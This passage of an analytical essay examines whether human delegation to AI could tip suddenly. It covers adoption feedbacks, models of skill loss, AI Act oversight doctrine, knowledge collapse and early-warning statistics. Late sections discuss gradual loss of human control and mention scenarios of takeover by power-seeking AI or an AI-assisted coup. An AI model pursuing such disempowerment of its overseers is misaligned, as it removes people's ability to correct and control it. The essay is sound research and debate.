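*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a field experiment, comes closer, at the level of workers. The median worker with access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, used it in 39% of weeks. The researchers examined whether the share of coworkers with a licence helped to predict use, but they could not estimate its causal effect. Such effects are generally hard to estimate because people who work together often have similar tasks. In *From Exposure to Adoption*, a one-standard-deviation increase in a job's exposure to AI was associated with a 10.1 percentage point increase in the probability of using it. Workers in the same trade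 may therefore adopt AI together without imitating one another, and counting this as imitation would lead to an overestimate of the slope.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a cultural feedback loop in which an AI system learns opinions from its users and repeats them back, so that users take their own views for independent confirmation. The group settles on a false belief if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the number of users, the weight the AI system gives each user's opinion, and the weight each user gives its answers. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. More users would make lock-in more likely, although Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give less weight to opinions from larger groups. Chat records provide some evidence of feedback. In real conversations with ChatGPT's underlying models, the range of concepts in users'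 messages dropped abruptly after some new versions came out and stayed lower, while in other cases it grew. This evidence is relevant to whether AI use narrows people's ideas, but much less to whether it draws in more users.

### A legal rule that could fail suddenly

Laws that keep people involved could also depend on how many people are still involved. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to override it. A client cannot easily see whether a provider has kept such people. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, considers one way the provider could prove it, by promising to pay the client several times its loss if the work fails. A provider with nobody able to catch the AI system's mistakes could not afford that promise.

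English courts refuse to enforce a penalty out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. In Bauer's model, they accept the upkeep of human oversight as such an interest only if the promise is large enough to distinguish providers who have it from those who do not. What counts is the amount that the market expects courts to enforce, so expectations about the law help to determine the law. If m is the expected multiple of the loss, and F(m) is the share of cases in which m is large enough, then

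next period's m = 1 + 3F(m)

The 3 is Bauer's figure for England. The equation has the same form as Granovetter's, with court cases in place of rioters. It has stable equilibria at 1, where clients recover only their loss, and at 4, where promises of oversight are taken seriously. The tipping point between them is 1.77.

The driver is the average multiple needed to make a promise convincing. It rises when AI errors become harder to prove, or when the reviewer and the producer of the work rely on the same underlying AI model. Bauer puts the driver at 2.13 today and the fold, where the equilibrium vanishes, at 3.05. As the driver rises toward the fold, the enforceable multiple stays at 4 for most of the way, then falls to 1 when the equilibrium vanishes.

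The model has two stable states and a true fold, but slowing down would give almost no early warning. Until the driver reaches about 2.93, roughly 87% of the way to the fold, every case lies below 4, so F is flat there and small disturbances disappear as fast as ever.

A shock could cause the collapse sooner. Some insurers began to exclude generative AI from their cover in January 2026. In Bauer's simulation, such an exclusion reduces what a provider can pay to 1.5 times the value of the work. The multiple falls below 1.77 in the third period and continues down to 1 even after the cover returns. An exclusion of only one period does no lasting damage.

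Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, set the model's numbers from legal sources and earlier work instead of estimating them. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised this interest. With the values chosen for American and Austrian law, the model has only one stable state. The reinforcing feedback in legal doctrine is therefore an assumption so far.

### What could keep adoption in check

If each new adopter instead makes a technology less attractive, both technologies survive in Arthur's model and the market ends up evenly split. The lead can still shift at random, but once one technology is far enough ahead, both types of buyer choose the one that is behind. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as good dam sites run out. AI could meet a similar limit if growing demand drives up the price of chips and electricity. Both technologies can also survive if returns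 rise at first and then level off, as they may once a provider has learned most of what it can from extra customers.

Human review can limit how much a single organisation gains from AI. If a hospital requires a doctor to check every scan, and its doctors can check 100 a day, an AI system that reads 150 a day only creates a queue. More AI then brings no gain until the hospital hires more doctors or relaxes the check. The check may also weaken without a rule change. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians diagnosing knee injuries, in which 45.5% of the errors made with AI assistance came from automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer.

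Adoption can also stall before it is complete. *The partial adoption trap* (2026) models health organisations in which the benefit of full adoption rises with the number of others that have fully adopted. Partial and full adoption can then both be stable, with a tipping point between them. If too few organisations begin with full adoption, they drift back to partial use. The rising benefit is again an assumption of the model.

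Regulation can limit delegation directly, but lawmakers can change that limit in a single step. The AI Act's oversight duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to December 2027.

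## Does losing skill through AI use create a tipping point?

A translator who hands every contract to an AI system gets less practice. As her own translations get worse, she has more reason to use the AI system. This loop could add to the pressures between firms, or operate without them. Several models published in 2026 give the strength at which the loop creates two stable states. In all of them skill can collapse suddenly, but only under conditions that nobody has yet measured.

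### Lost skill against lost originality

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, imagine a population in which each person either works alone or uses AI. Let x be the share who use AI and s the average unaided skill, from 0 to 1. Working alone pays b_h·s. Using AI pays b_a − cx, where b_a is the basic benefit of AI and serves as the driver. The term cx is a crowding cost, because AI-assisted work loses originality as more people produce similar things. People tend to copy those who earn more, so

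dx/dt = x(1 − x)(b_a − cx − b_h·s) + m(1 − 2x)

ds/dt = ε(1 − (1 − η)x − s)

The bracketed term in the first equation is AI's advantage over working alone, and m is the rate at which people switch for reasons unrelated to that advantage. In the second, ε (epsilon) is how fast skill changes and η (eta) is the skill a habitual AI user keeps.

Once skill has settled, AI's advantage equals b_a − b_h + Γx, where

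Γ = b_h(1 − η) − c

Γ (gamma) is the effect of lost skill minus the effect of crowding. If it is positive, each new user makes AI more attractive to everyone else. Two stable states are possible only if the skill effect exceeds crowding by enough to withstand the random switching (Γ > 8m). If crowding is stronger, the population settles at a single mix of the two ways of working.

With the illustrative values b_h = 1, c = 0.25, η = 0 and m = 0.002, Γ is 0.75, which easily passes the test. Low and high AI use are both stable when b_a is between 0.325 and 0.925. Above 0.925, almost everyone switches to AI, and they don't switch back until b_a falls below 0.325.

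This version treats everyone who works alone as having average skill. In fact they would be better than average, because they keep practising, so a fall in average skill makes working alone less unattractive than the equations suggest. When Frigerio and colleagues tracked each person's skill, the range with two stable states shrank to between 0.79 and 0.96. The condition becomes

b_h(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c > 8m

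where ρ (rho) is the speed at which skills change divided by the speed at which people change their habits. The narrower range is for a ρ of about 1. Above roughly 2.8, the two stable states disappear.

If an unused skill halves in 50 days, people who reconsider their use of AI every day have a ρ of about 0.014, and the feedback loop keeps nearly all its strength. People who stick with a choice for several months have a ρ of around 1. They are less likely than the first group to tip together, and more likely to split into experts and people who depend on AI.

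### A fold at 5% adoption

The table shows the average-skill version approaching its upper fold, with ε = 0.05. The recovery times come from solving the equations for a small disturbance, again assuming that unused skill halves in 50 days.

| Benefit of AI, b_a | Share using AI | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.598 | 0.5% | 73 days |
| 0.795 | 1% | 77 days |
| 0.887 | 2% | 102 days |
| 0.913 | 3% | 169 days |
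| 0.922 | 4% | 1 year |
| 0.925 | 5% | 8 years |

The fold lies at about 5.2% adoption, and just beyond it adoption jumps to over 99%. Recovery from disturbances slows before the fold, but most of the slowing comes after b_a has passed 0.887. By then a disturbance takes months to fade, so measuring the slowing would require the benefit of AI to stay almost constant for years.

An occupation with more than 5% of its members using AI has not necessarily tipped. The 5% figure is roughly √(m/Γ), and nobody has estimated m from data. If m were ten times larger, the fold would be at about 17%. The fold also moves if crowding is not proportional to adoption. If crowding rises steeply at first and then levels off, a stable mixture of human and AI work can tip into almost complete reliance on AI. Also, x includes only people who rely on AI for a particular task, a much smaller group than those who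 have tried it.

As in Granovetter's bell-curve example, a population can be close to tipping while AI use looks negligible. In the model, a warning means something different in a trade where AI use is already the norm. If that trade is in the high-use state, the only tipping point ahead is the lower fold, so critical slowing down would come before a return to human work.

That return becomes harder if AI systems produce more varied work, because crowding then does less to discourage their use. In one example, greater variety moves the lower fold from 0.79 to 0.65 but the upper one only from 0.96 to 0.95. Helping AI users keep their skill makes the return easier. The average-skill version no longer has two stable states if habitual users keep about 73% of full skill.

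### Skills that are hard to learn or rebuild

Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, models one person with one tool. Now s is that person's unaided skill, x the share of steps handed to the tool, and a the tool's availability, from 0 to 1, which is the driver. With Krakauer's baseline numbers,

ds/dt = (1 − x)(T − s) − 1.2xs

dx/dt = 3a·g(s)(1 − x) − (1.1 − a)x

Doing a step unaided raises skill towards a ceiling T, and handing it to the tool erodes skill. T is the share of the tool's workings that a user can reconstruct, which is high for a map and low for satellite navigation. The temptation to use the tool rises sharply as skill drops past 0.5, because the function g(s) goes from close to 0 when skill is well above 0.5 to close to 1 when it is well below.

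With T = 1, folds occur at availabilities of about 0.38 and 0.87. A well-trained person stays skilled until availability passes 0.87, while a beginner becomes dependent above 0.38. Between these values, two people with the same tool could therefore end up in opposite states because one learned the skill before getting the tool.

Krakauer then adds a cost of learning and maintaining the skill. As this cost rises, the folds move closer together. Above a critical cost of about 0.86 there are no folds, and skill declines continuously as the tool becomes more available. So the skills that take the most effort to acquire might fade without a tipping point.

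Even where there is a fold, recovery can slow for another reason. For a skilled user, solving the equations gives a recovery rate of 0.59 at an availability of 0.4 and 0.16 at 0.8. But people also put a tool down less readily when it is more available, which the term 1.1 − a represents in the second equation. Because of this, the rate would still fall from about 0.7 to 0.3 if lost skill had no effect on reliance and there were no fold, so the fall is less useful as an early warning than it looks.

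Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, is concerned with the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, written z. People maintain it by exploring, which means diagnosing, testing and revising for themselves. If AI use at intensity a reduces exploration to e = 0.85 − 0.6a, then

dz/dt = 4e·z^γ(1 − z) − (1 − e)z

γ determines how much rebuilding an ability depends on already having some of it. The model has a fold only if γ is greater than 1, meaning that rebuilding has increasing returns. With γ = 2, halving someone's ability cuts the z^γ term in their gain from practice to a quarter.

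With γ = 2, the fold is at e = 0.5, where AI use is a ≈ 0.583. Any equilibrium above zero satisfies 4e·z(1 − z) = 1 − e. Since z(1 − z) is at most 1/4, the left side is at most e, so such an equilibrium requires e to be at least 0.5.

Before the fold, ability falls from 0.95 without AI to 0.71 at a = 0.5 and then to 0.5, after which it collapses. The recovery rate falls from 2.9 to 0.67 over the first part of that decline. This is a much earlier signal than in the model of Frigerio and colleagues, but detecting it would require testing people on unfamiliar problems, because output on routine work could stay high throughout.

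Battu's numbers are illustrative, and whether γ exceeds 1 probably depends on who has lost the skill. A firm that has dismissed its experienced staff has nobody to train new recruits, so increasing returns are plausible. An individual may recover more easily. Krakauer draws on Bjork and Bjork's (1992) theory that an unused skill can remain in memory even when it becomes hard to retrieve. AI can also increase exploration, for instance by proposing competing explanations for the user to test, in which case Battu's collapse does not occur.

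### A proposal to watch skill for slowing down

Park and colleagues, who suggest monitoring measures of skill for critical slowing down, use equations that do not support their proposal well. Let H be human skill, D the share of work delegated and K the capability of AI relative to human experts. Then

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

In this model, α is the speed of learning, β the speed of forgetting, γ people's readiness to delegate when AI outperforms them, and δ the strength of social pressure. The state with full skill and no delegation is stable whenever K is below 1, while the state with no skill and complete delegation is always stable. Near the skilled state, a small rise in delegation fades at the rate γ(1 − K), which reaches zero only at K = 1.

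Yet Park and colleagues put the critical threshold at about K = 0.85, based on simulations of 100 people over 200 steps, repeated 50 times for each value of K. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, then dropped to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. Chance causes this earlier drop, so it is noise-induced tipping and may come with little warning.

Monitoring skill itself could also miss the slowing. Suppose people lose some skill over a long holiday but delegate no more than before. Near the skilled state in these equations, their skill recovers at a rate of 1.01α, however capable AI has become. Delegation recovers more slowly as K rises, so a record of skill would show the slowing only if the disturbance had also changed how much people delegate.

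We may also have already passed the proposed threshold. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing AI scores on four professional and academic benchmarks by human experts' scores. GPT-4 reached an average of 0.86 in March 2023, two models from 2024 reached 0.94, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. Much stronger models have followed. If these estimates are right, it is too late to warn of the threshold before we reach it. However, Park and colleagues think benchmarks may overstate what AI can do in real work, in which case the distance to the threshold is unknown.

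Park and colleagues also fitted the skill equation to 102 national mathematics scores from PISA, the international school test, covering 15 countries. The fit is close, with an R² of 0.946 from three parameters. But they took the level of technology use from figures on internet adoption instead of letting the model generate it. They therefore tested whether technology use goes with lower scores, but not the other half of the loop, in which lower skill leads to more use. They say that current evidence supports their decay rates but not two stable states or a critical threshold.

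### What the experiments on skill loss found

Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Park and colleagues report that after four 90-minute sessions, students with unrestricted access scored 17% lower than a control group on an exam without AI. Park and colleagues say that a version offering hints instead of answers eliminated this loss, while Liu and colleagues say it partly reduced it.

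Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at several medical centres. Park and colleagues report that after 12 weeks of AI-assisted colonoscopies, these doctors' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, was 21% lower without AI. This result is more relevant to delegation than one from a school exam, because the doctors were already skilled and the task was part of their job. But the study was observational, so something else that changed over the same period could explain part of the fall.

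*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in all. In the first, one group worked through 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant that supplied correct answers on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

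That gap was probably inflated, because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and AI could help weak participants avoid exclusion. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a test taken beforehand. The AI group solved 71% of the problems and the control group 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76% and the control group 89%.

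How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison does not establish cause. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiments cannot distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a brief loss of motivation.

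There is better evidence that lost practice has lasting effects. Krakauer uses a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, covering 53 studies, in which skills declined steadily over a year without use. Krakauer's fit to the results gives a half-life of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 for physical ones.

None of this shows two stable states. A fall in skill between two measurements could be part of a steady decline, a gradual levelling off or the start of a collapse. The loop must also be strong enough to produce two stable states. In the average-skill model of Frigerio and colleagues, with their other values unchanged, they can exist only if habitual AI users lose more than about 27% of their skill, so a permanent loss of 17% or 21% would be too small. Longer use might well cause greater losses, and the 27% depends on an assumed crowding cost. Still, the calculation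 shows how skill could decline substantially without creating a threshold.

There is less evidence on the rest of the loop. Krakauer cites an experiment by Storm, Stone and Benjamin (2017) in which looking up answers online made people more likely to look up the next ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers from AI may make unaided work feel slower and more tiring, which would encourage further use, but they did not test this.

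### Raising access and then lowering it

Krakauer proposes an experiment that could show whether skill has two stable states. Researchers would gradually make a tool more available to a group of people until their unaided skill collapsed, then make it less available again and keep testing the same people. If skill has one equilibrium at each level of availability, it should recover at the same levels at which it fell. If it has two, people should stay dependent at levels where they were previously skilled. In Krakauer's model, they would lose the skill when availability reached 0.87 and recover it only when availability fell to about 0.38.

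Slow relearning could produce the same pattern for a while, so the researchers would have to hold each level until skill stopped changing. With a half-life of about 48 days for cognitive skills, that could take most of a year per level. In Battu's version, everyone would end at the same level of AI use, some after a period of heavy use and others after light use, and a random selection would receive retraining. If brief retraining permanently closed the gap between the groups, that would be good evidence of two stable states, because it would show that people need only a push past the threshold.

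Krakauer rates the current evidence for two stable states as moderate and indirect. Most of it comes from aviation, where pilots who rarely fly by hand lose confidence and so rely more on the autopilot.

### A collapse of shared knowledge

Knowledge could also collapse even if each person makes good decisions. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, such as how bonds work, from knowledge of a person's own circumstances, such as how much risk they can afford. A good decision needs both. People who study a problem learn about their own case and add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares.

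An AI system that gives accurate personal advice makes studying less worthwhile. Each person saves time and may make better decisions, but adds less to the general knowledge that everyone shares. As that knowledge shrinks, studying becomes less rewarding, and people do even less of it. If their effort responds strongly enough to its rewards, there are two stable states, one with high general knowledge and one with none. More accurate AI makes it easier to fall into the state with none, and beyond a certain accuracy the high-knowledge state disappears.

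A temporary restriction could therefore fail if it ended too soon. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a remedy that starts with a moratorium on AI agents until shared knowledge has recovered past the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on the agents' accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people learn would also make collapse less likely, without limiting AI.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the result depends on how strongly effort responds, which nobody has measured. It also disputes the assumption that AI cannot add to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI-generated knowledge in an extension of their model. A collapse is still possible there unless AI can fully replace human effort, but some general knowledge survives it. The best-known evidence is a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website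 where programmers answer one another's questions. Fewer posts need not mean less new knowledge, since AI may be answering the routine questions.

### How far does skill stand for influence?

Skill matters to human influence because people who can still do a job can check an AI system's work, refuse its advice or take the job back. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also relies on firms and governments needing people, and they need people less when those people can no longer do the work. But demand for a skill can fall even if people keep it. For example, translators could remain as good as ever and still lose their customers to a cheaper AI system.

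Averages can also hide how unevenly skill is spread. Frigerio and colleagues show that two populations can have the same AI use and the same average skill even though everybody in one is moderately competent, while the other has some experts and many people who can do little unaided. The experts might keep AI systems under effective control, but most people would depend on those experts to do so.

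Krakauer comes closer to addressing influence in an extension where the user is unsure what to aim for. If the tool is better at working out a goal and at least as good at everything else, letting it choose the goal gets the task done fastest. The user then carries out the tool's plan and cannot easily take over again if the reasoning behind it is too extensive to learn. This result is theoretical, without data on how often people let a tool choose their goals in this way.

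People can also have influence without skill, as a client does when she can question her accountant, and skilled people can lose their influence. For example, judges who sign AI-drafted rulings without reading them have given up most of their influence, even if they could all still write a good ruling unaided.

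## Could human influence drain away with no tipping point at all?

If the feedbacks between firms, or between skill and AI use, are too weak to create two stable states, people can still end up delegating nearly everything. The single equilibrium can shift toward more delegation as AI improves, and society can shift with it. There would be no sudden jump, and perhaps no critical slowing down.

### A cliff on the chart without a fold

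Take the hospital again, and suppose that AI gets steadily cheaper. For each kind of scan there is a price below which the hospital hands the work to AI, and that price does not depend on who reads the other scans. A few kinds go early, a few hold out, and most fall in between. The share of scans that AI reads can then follow a logistic curve:

share = 100% / (1 + e^(−(t − 10)))

Here t is the time in years. The share is 0.7% in year 5, 12% in year 8, 50% in year 10, 88% in year 12 and 99% in year 15. Each price has only one equilibrium, even though the change looks like a cliff on a 20-year chart. If AI stopped getting cheaper in year 9, the share would stay at 27%. If the price rose again, the share would fall back along the same curve.

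Suppose the hospital also keeps its earlier recovery rate of 0.5 per week. Even at its fastest, the equilibrium rises by only about half a point a week, so the actual share trails it by about one point. The share recovers from a software failure as fast in year 12 as in year 8. If the shocks keep the same strength, say σ = 2, the share fluctuates around its trend with a variance of 4 and a weekly autocorrelation of 0.61. Neither statistic changes as the proportion of scans read by doctors falls from 88% in year 8 to 12% in year 12, so steady statistics are not evidence that people are keeping their influence.

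Variance can also rise for reasons unrelated to recovery. Suppose the hospital handles 400 scans a week and assigns each one independently to AI or a doctor, and the probability of choosing AI follows the logistic curve. Chance alone gives AI's weekly share a standard deviation of 1.1 points when AI reads 5% of the scans and 2.5 points when it reads half. The variance rises fivefold and then falls again after the halfway point, although one week's deviation has no effect on the next.

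*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* similarly argues that several changes may combine to make control over AI deteriorate steeply without any sharp threshold, and it illustrates this with the same S-shaped curve. Conversely, tipping points that do exist are easy to miss. If 500 trades each tipped suddenly but in different years, a national total could still rise smoothly.

### When a smooth change slows recovery

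The hospital's recovery rate stayed constant because the example assumed it. In other systems with a single equilibrium, recovery slows partway through the change and then speeds up again. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, compared such a system with one that has a fold. They used a standard model of vegetation and grazing animals:

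dV/dt = V(1 − V/K) − cV²/(V² + 1)

V is the amount of vegetation, c is the grazing pressure (the driver), and K is the amount of vegetation the land could support without grazers. With K = 10, the vegetation collapses at a fold when c reaches about 2.60, and it returns only once c falls below about 1.79. With K = 2, the vegetation declines gradually as c rises and recovers along the same path as c falls.

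Kéfi and colleagues simulated 200 readings at each level of grazing, using the same random shocks each time. Variability and autocorrelation rose both in the system with a tipping point and, less steeply, in the one that changed smoothly. Solving the equation gives the recovery rates that explain this result.

| Grazing pressure c | Recovery rate, smooth decline (K = 2) | Recovery rate, fold ahead (K = 10) |
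|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 2.6 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

Up to a grazing pressure of 1, the smooth system slows down more than the one heading for a collapse. Its variance doubles, and the autocorrelation between readings one time unit apart rises from 0.37 to 0.61. Someone who compared the two systems at that point would wrongly worry more about the smooth one. The difference becomes clear only later, when recovery speeds up again in the smooth system and almost stops in the other.

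The reason is that slow recovery measures how sensitive a system is to its driver. When the driver changes a little, it pushes the system away from its old equilibrium, and the system moves until its own pull cancels the push. For small changes,

shift in the equilibrium = push from the driver / λ

If a price cut pushes the hospital's AI share up at 1 point a week, the share settles 2 points higher when λ is 0.5 and 10 points higher when λ is 0.1. At a fold λ reaches zero, so even a tiny push can have a large effect. In the smooth grazing system λ never falls below 0.5, which limits the effect of a push. The hospital's steep curve came entirely from a strong push, while the pull stayed the same, so recovery did not slow.

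Recovery can even slow to a complete stop without a jump. In another model that Kéfi and colleagues tested, the animals eat a constant fraction c of the vegetation per unit of time. With a growth rate of 1, the recovery rate is 1 − c, and the vegetation declines linearly to zero as c approaches 1. The variance and autocorrelation behave much as they do before a fold. Work by human translators could disappear in this way, with critical slowing down throughout but no sudden collapse.

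Kéfi and colleagues found that the two statistics did not distinguish these cases, but the state of the system can help. It usually changes little before a fold, whereas in the straight-line decline it falls visibly towards zero. If recovery slowed while people still made nearly all the decisions they used to make, a hidden threshold would be more plausible than if their share had already fallen by half. Making that comparison requires a record of the level of human influence as well as its fluctuations.

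Other evidence can help us judge how likely a jump is. Kéfi and colleagues mention abrupt changes in the past, observations that cluster around separate levels, and a known mechanism that could create two stable states. Researchers have proposed such mechanisms for delegation but have not shown that they are strong enough to create two stable states. If most hospitals facing similar prices and rules gave AI either 10% or 90% of their scans, that would suggest two stable states, though other differences among the hospitals could produce the same pattern.

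So if somebody found slowing down in a record of delegation, the safest conclusion would be that people's position had become more sensitive to shocks and to further improvements in AI. That might justify action even if no jump were coming. But Kéfi and colleagues point out that a false prediction can also do harm, because people may take expensive measures against a collapse that was never going to happen.

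### Do the accounts of gradual loss need a threshold?

Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds with or without a tipping point. Whether there is one depends on how strong the feedbacks are, which they do not say.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes something closer to pure drift. It defines humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and change goals, although no central authority exercises it. People can lose that control as many local acts of delegation accumulate, even though each is often rational. The paper allows that the loss may become irreversible in extreme cases, but its description of the process includes no threshold.

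*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) asserts that a tipping point comes when AI outcompetes people so thoroughly that relying on human decisions, creativity or care no longer makes sense, and that people then gradually lose the skills. But the moment when AI becomes the better choice is a break-even point, like the price at which the hospital hands over one kind of scan. If different tasks reach that point in different years, total delegation can change smoothly. The loss of skill that follows could add a true tipping point if it drives further delegation strongly enough.

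The comparison with a slowly heated frog, from Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), requires a threshold. In her scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has worn away trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, and economic crashes, riots and wars follow. The argument depends on the earlier harms having left society unable to absorb the attack.

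Kasirzadeh leaves estimating the thresholds to other research and treats the search for early-warning signals as an open question. Whether critical slowing down could provide such a signal depends on how society loses its resilience. Near a fold, slow recovery from small disturbances gives some indication of the danger from large ones. But if many power grid operators adopted the same AI software, a single attack could disable all their grids at once, even though engineers might still repair everyday faults as quickly as before.

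Her scenario also ends in the breakdown of civilisation, which is different from people losing influence over an economy that still works. Evidence of a threshold for breakdown would not establish that there is one for this loss of influence.

A more direct argument for a threshold is that losing influence can destroy the means of getting it back. To take a decision away from an AI system, a city council must notice a problem, agree on a response and have staff who can carry it out. If delegation weakens these abilities, each loss of influence makes the next harder to resist. The council could pass the point of no return while it still made most of its decisions, and it might discover this only when it tried to reverse one. As with adoption, though, this feedback creates a threshold only if it is stronger than whatever restores human influence, such as voters replacing the council.

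*Why do we need social singularity* puts much more weight on such resistance. It criticizes Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for including only feedback that makes matters worse. This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who discusses society's capacity for self-correction and how it might fail. But history supports the paper's expectation that people will resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023.

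Resistance makes a smooth drift less likely but doesn't rule it out. Even by the paper's account, the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Unions could win back some work after every round of layoffs while employment recovered to a lower level each time. Each recovery would then look healthy even as people lost influence.

The paper instead predicts that different countries will take different paths, with sudden political breaks. It acknowledges that human influence could decline gradually for a long time before unrest or revolution interrupted the decline. Such a break could restrict AI and restore human influence, or it could strengthen those already in power. Even if a warning of a break were correct, we would not know from it whether people would gain or lose.

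We need a further argument to call a loss of human influence permanent, meaning that no realistic way back remains. People who delegate a great deal may still be able to replace the AI system or change its instructions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* also warns that a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery has become impossible.

A loss of human influence could last indefinitely without a fold, even though a smooth drift can be undone if its driver reverses. In the hospital example, a higher price for AI brings the doctors back, though the example assumes that they can still do the work. But AI is unlikely to become less capable or much more expensive by itself, so reversing the drift would take a deliberate change, such as a tax on AI or a law reserving certain decisions for people. Those who wanted such a law would need enough political influence to pass it, and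 they might have lost that influence along with the work. However, nobody has shown that political influence would decline that far.

It is also uncertain who would lose influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique posted on a discussion forum, argues that gradual scenarios tend either to rely on misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its users did not intend) or to end with a few people holding power. It also argues that scenarios that avoid both are less plausible than a takeover by power-seeking AI or an AI-assisted coup. If that is right, a smooth drift might leave most people with little influence and a small group with a great deal. A measure of how much people decide overall could then stay level, because it would count that group's decisions as human influence.

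## Which kinds of tipping give little or no warning?

Delegation could have a tipping point but give no warning of it, because a system can leave a stable equilibrium without first recovering more slowly from disturbances. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three kinds of tipping by cause.

Critical slowing down can warn of bifurcation-induced tipping, which comes at the end of a slow approach to a fold or a similar point. It gives little or no warning of two other kinds. In noise-induced tipping, chance shocks push the system out of an equilibrium that is still stable. In rate-induced tipping, the equilibrium stays stable but moves faster than the system can follow.

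A hospital could in principle tip in any of these ways. AI could slowly become cheaper until the doctors no longer read enough scans to stay competent. If many doctors fell ill at once one winter, the hospital could hand work to AI and never take it back. New AI versions could arrive faster than doctors can learn to check them. Ashwin and colleagues note that these causes can combine.

### A jump caused by chance

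In the fold equation from earlier, dx/dt = μ − x², with μ held at 1, the stable equilibrium is at x = 1 and the unstable one is at x = −1. To tip the system, random shocks have to carry it from the stable equilibrium to the unstable one, against the pull back toward x = 1. Adding up that pull over the distance gives a barrier height of 4/3.

The expected wait before a jump follows from a formula by the physicist Hendrik Kramers, which Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, apply to a fold of this shape. With shocks of strength σ, it gives

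expected wait ≈ π·e^(2 × barrier/σ²) = π·e^(8/(3σ²))

The strength of the shocks is in the exponent, so a small increase shortens the wait enormously.

| Strength of shocks σ | Recovery rate λ | Variance | Expected wait, in time units | Chance of a jump within 100 time units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.06 | 135,000 | 0.07% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.09 | 5,200 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.12 | 725 | 13% |

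The recovery rate and the autocorrelation are the same in every row. The variance doubles, but without a rise in autocorrelation an observer would put this down to stronger shocks and see no reason for alarm.

There is also no trend to detect before the jump, because while conditions stay the same, a system that has survived 700 time units is no more likely to jump soon than it was at the start.

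Chance can also tip a system early as it approaches a fold. If σ stays at 0.5 and μ falls from 1 to 0.62, the expected wait for a jump again drops to roughly 730 time units, but the recovery rate falls only from 2 to 1.57, which would be hard to detect in a short record. The chance-driven threshold in Park, Kim and Han's simulations of delegation is an early jump of this sort.

With a good enough model, researchers can estimate the risk of a jump even when there is no warning signal. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple model of the Atlantic currents that gives a 15% probability of a partial collapse within 100 years. A similar estimate for delegation would require the height of the barrier, which nobody has measured.

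### The dispute over Greenland's ice

Climate researchers disagree about which past shifts happened by chance. Dakos and colleagues took the rising autocorrelation in their eight climate records as evidence of approaching thresholds. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen (2010) studied the Dansgaard–Oeschger events, abrupt warmings during the last glacial period that are recorded in Greenland's ice. According to Ritchie and Sieber, Ditlevsen and Johnsen found no rise in variance before these events and no clear pattern in the autocorrelation. They concluded that chance shocks had caused the warmings.

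Both sides could be right, since different shifts can have different causes. A missing signal is also fairly weak evidence that no slowing occurred, because slowing can be hard to detect in a short or noisy record. But if Ditlevsen and Johnsen are right, a system as large as the North Atlantic climate has tipped repeatedly without this warning.

Chance jumps can also make recovery appear to have slowed. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that jumped purely by chance and found more false alarms than usual before the jumps, as Ritchie and Sieber (2016) report in *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping*. This is probably because a chance jump usually takes several shocks in the same direction. These shocks leave large, similar deviations at the end of the record, which raise both the variance and the autocorrelation.

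Records chosen because they end in a collapse may show warning signs even where no threshold was approaching. The ecologist John Drake is more hopeful and suggests that people can anticipate some chance jumps. He adds that anyone who acts on such signs has to weigh the strength of the evidence against the harm a false alarm would do.

### A driver that moves too fast

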